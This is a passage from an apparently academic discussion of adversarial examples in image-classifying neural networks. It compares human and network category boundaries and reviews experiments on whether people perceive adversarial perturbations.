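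In a space with thousands of dimensions, a boundary can be too close to a photograph in one direction and too far away in another. A network that resists attacks exploiting one fault may therefore be vulnerable to attacks exploiting the other. Borji's adversarially trained network withstood ordinary attacks on 45% of photographs, but his own attack succeeded every time. Across his defended and undefended CIFAR-10 networks, resistance to the two attacks was uncorrelated (r ≈ −0.02), although he compared only a handful. Pushing the boundary outwards could even make undersensitivity worse if the boundary moves past the point where people change their answer.

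If a network shared people's category boundaries, images on its boundary should look ambiguous to people, and images that people find ambiguous should lie near its boundary.

### Different answers, different features or different limits

Researchers describe all of these results as evidence of a gap between people and networks, but they don't always mean the same gap. People and networks may give different answers to the same picture, or they may reach their answers from different features. They may also be able to use the same features but differ in eyesight or viewing time.

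Experiments with boundary images and controversial stimuli directly measure how people's answers differ from networks' answers. For example, Reznik and colleagues found that people agree with one another more often than networks agree with people. These experiments don't show which features the people or the networks used.

The relabelling experiment is better evidence about features, at least for the networks. It shows that patterns in the perturbations can support fairly accurate classification without help from the visible object. The small preferences in Veerabadran and colleagues' paired comparisons suggest that people use some of the same information but give it much less weight. A network can label ordinary photographs just as people do while relying on speckle, so different features needn't produce different answers.

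Limits of eyesight are harder to separate from differences in features. Suppose a person knows that speckle distinguishes ships from cars but can see it only through visual noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten times speckle's natural variation. The best weight for speckle then falls from 40 to about 0.4. This person would again consider the classifier's boundary image about 88% likely to be a ship. Someone who didn't know about speckle would give the same answer, so responses to a single boundary image can't show which explanation is correct.

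People could usually identify the original class from Menn and colleagues' rescaled perturbations, which suggests that network and human boundaries differ partly because the perturbations are normally hard to see. However, averaging over many networks had also made those perturbations clearer. Buckner's question about whether people would use the features if they could see them remains open. An experiment could test this by training people with enlarged perturbations and then checking whether they use the same patterns in ordinary photographs.

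Viewing time seems to matter less, since perturbations still affected people's answers when Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and when Gaziv and colleagues showed their pictures for longer.
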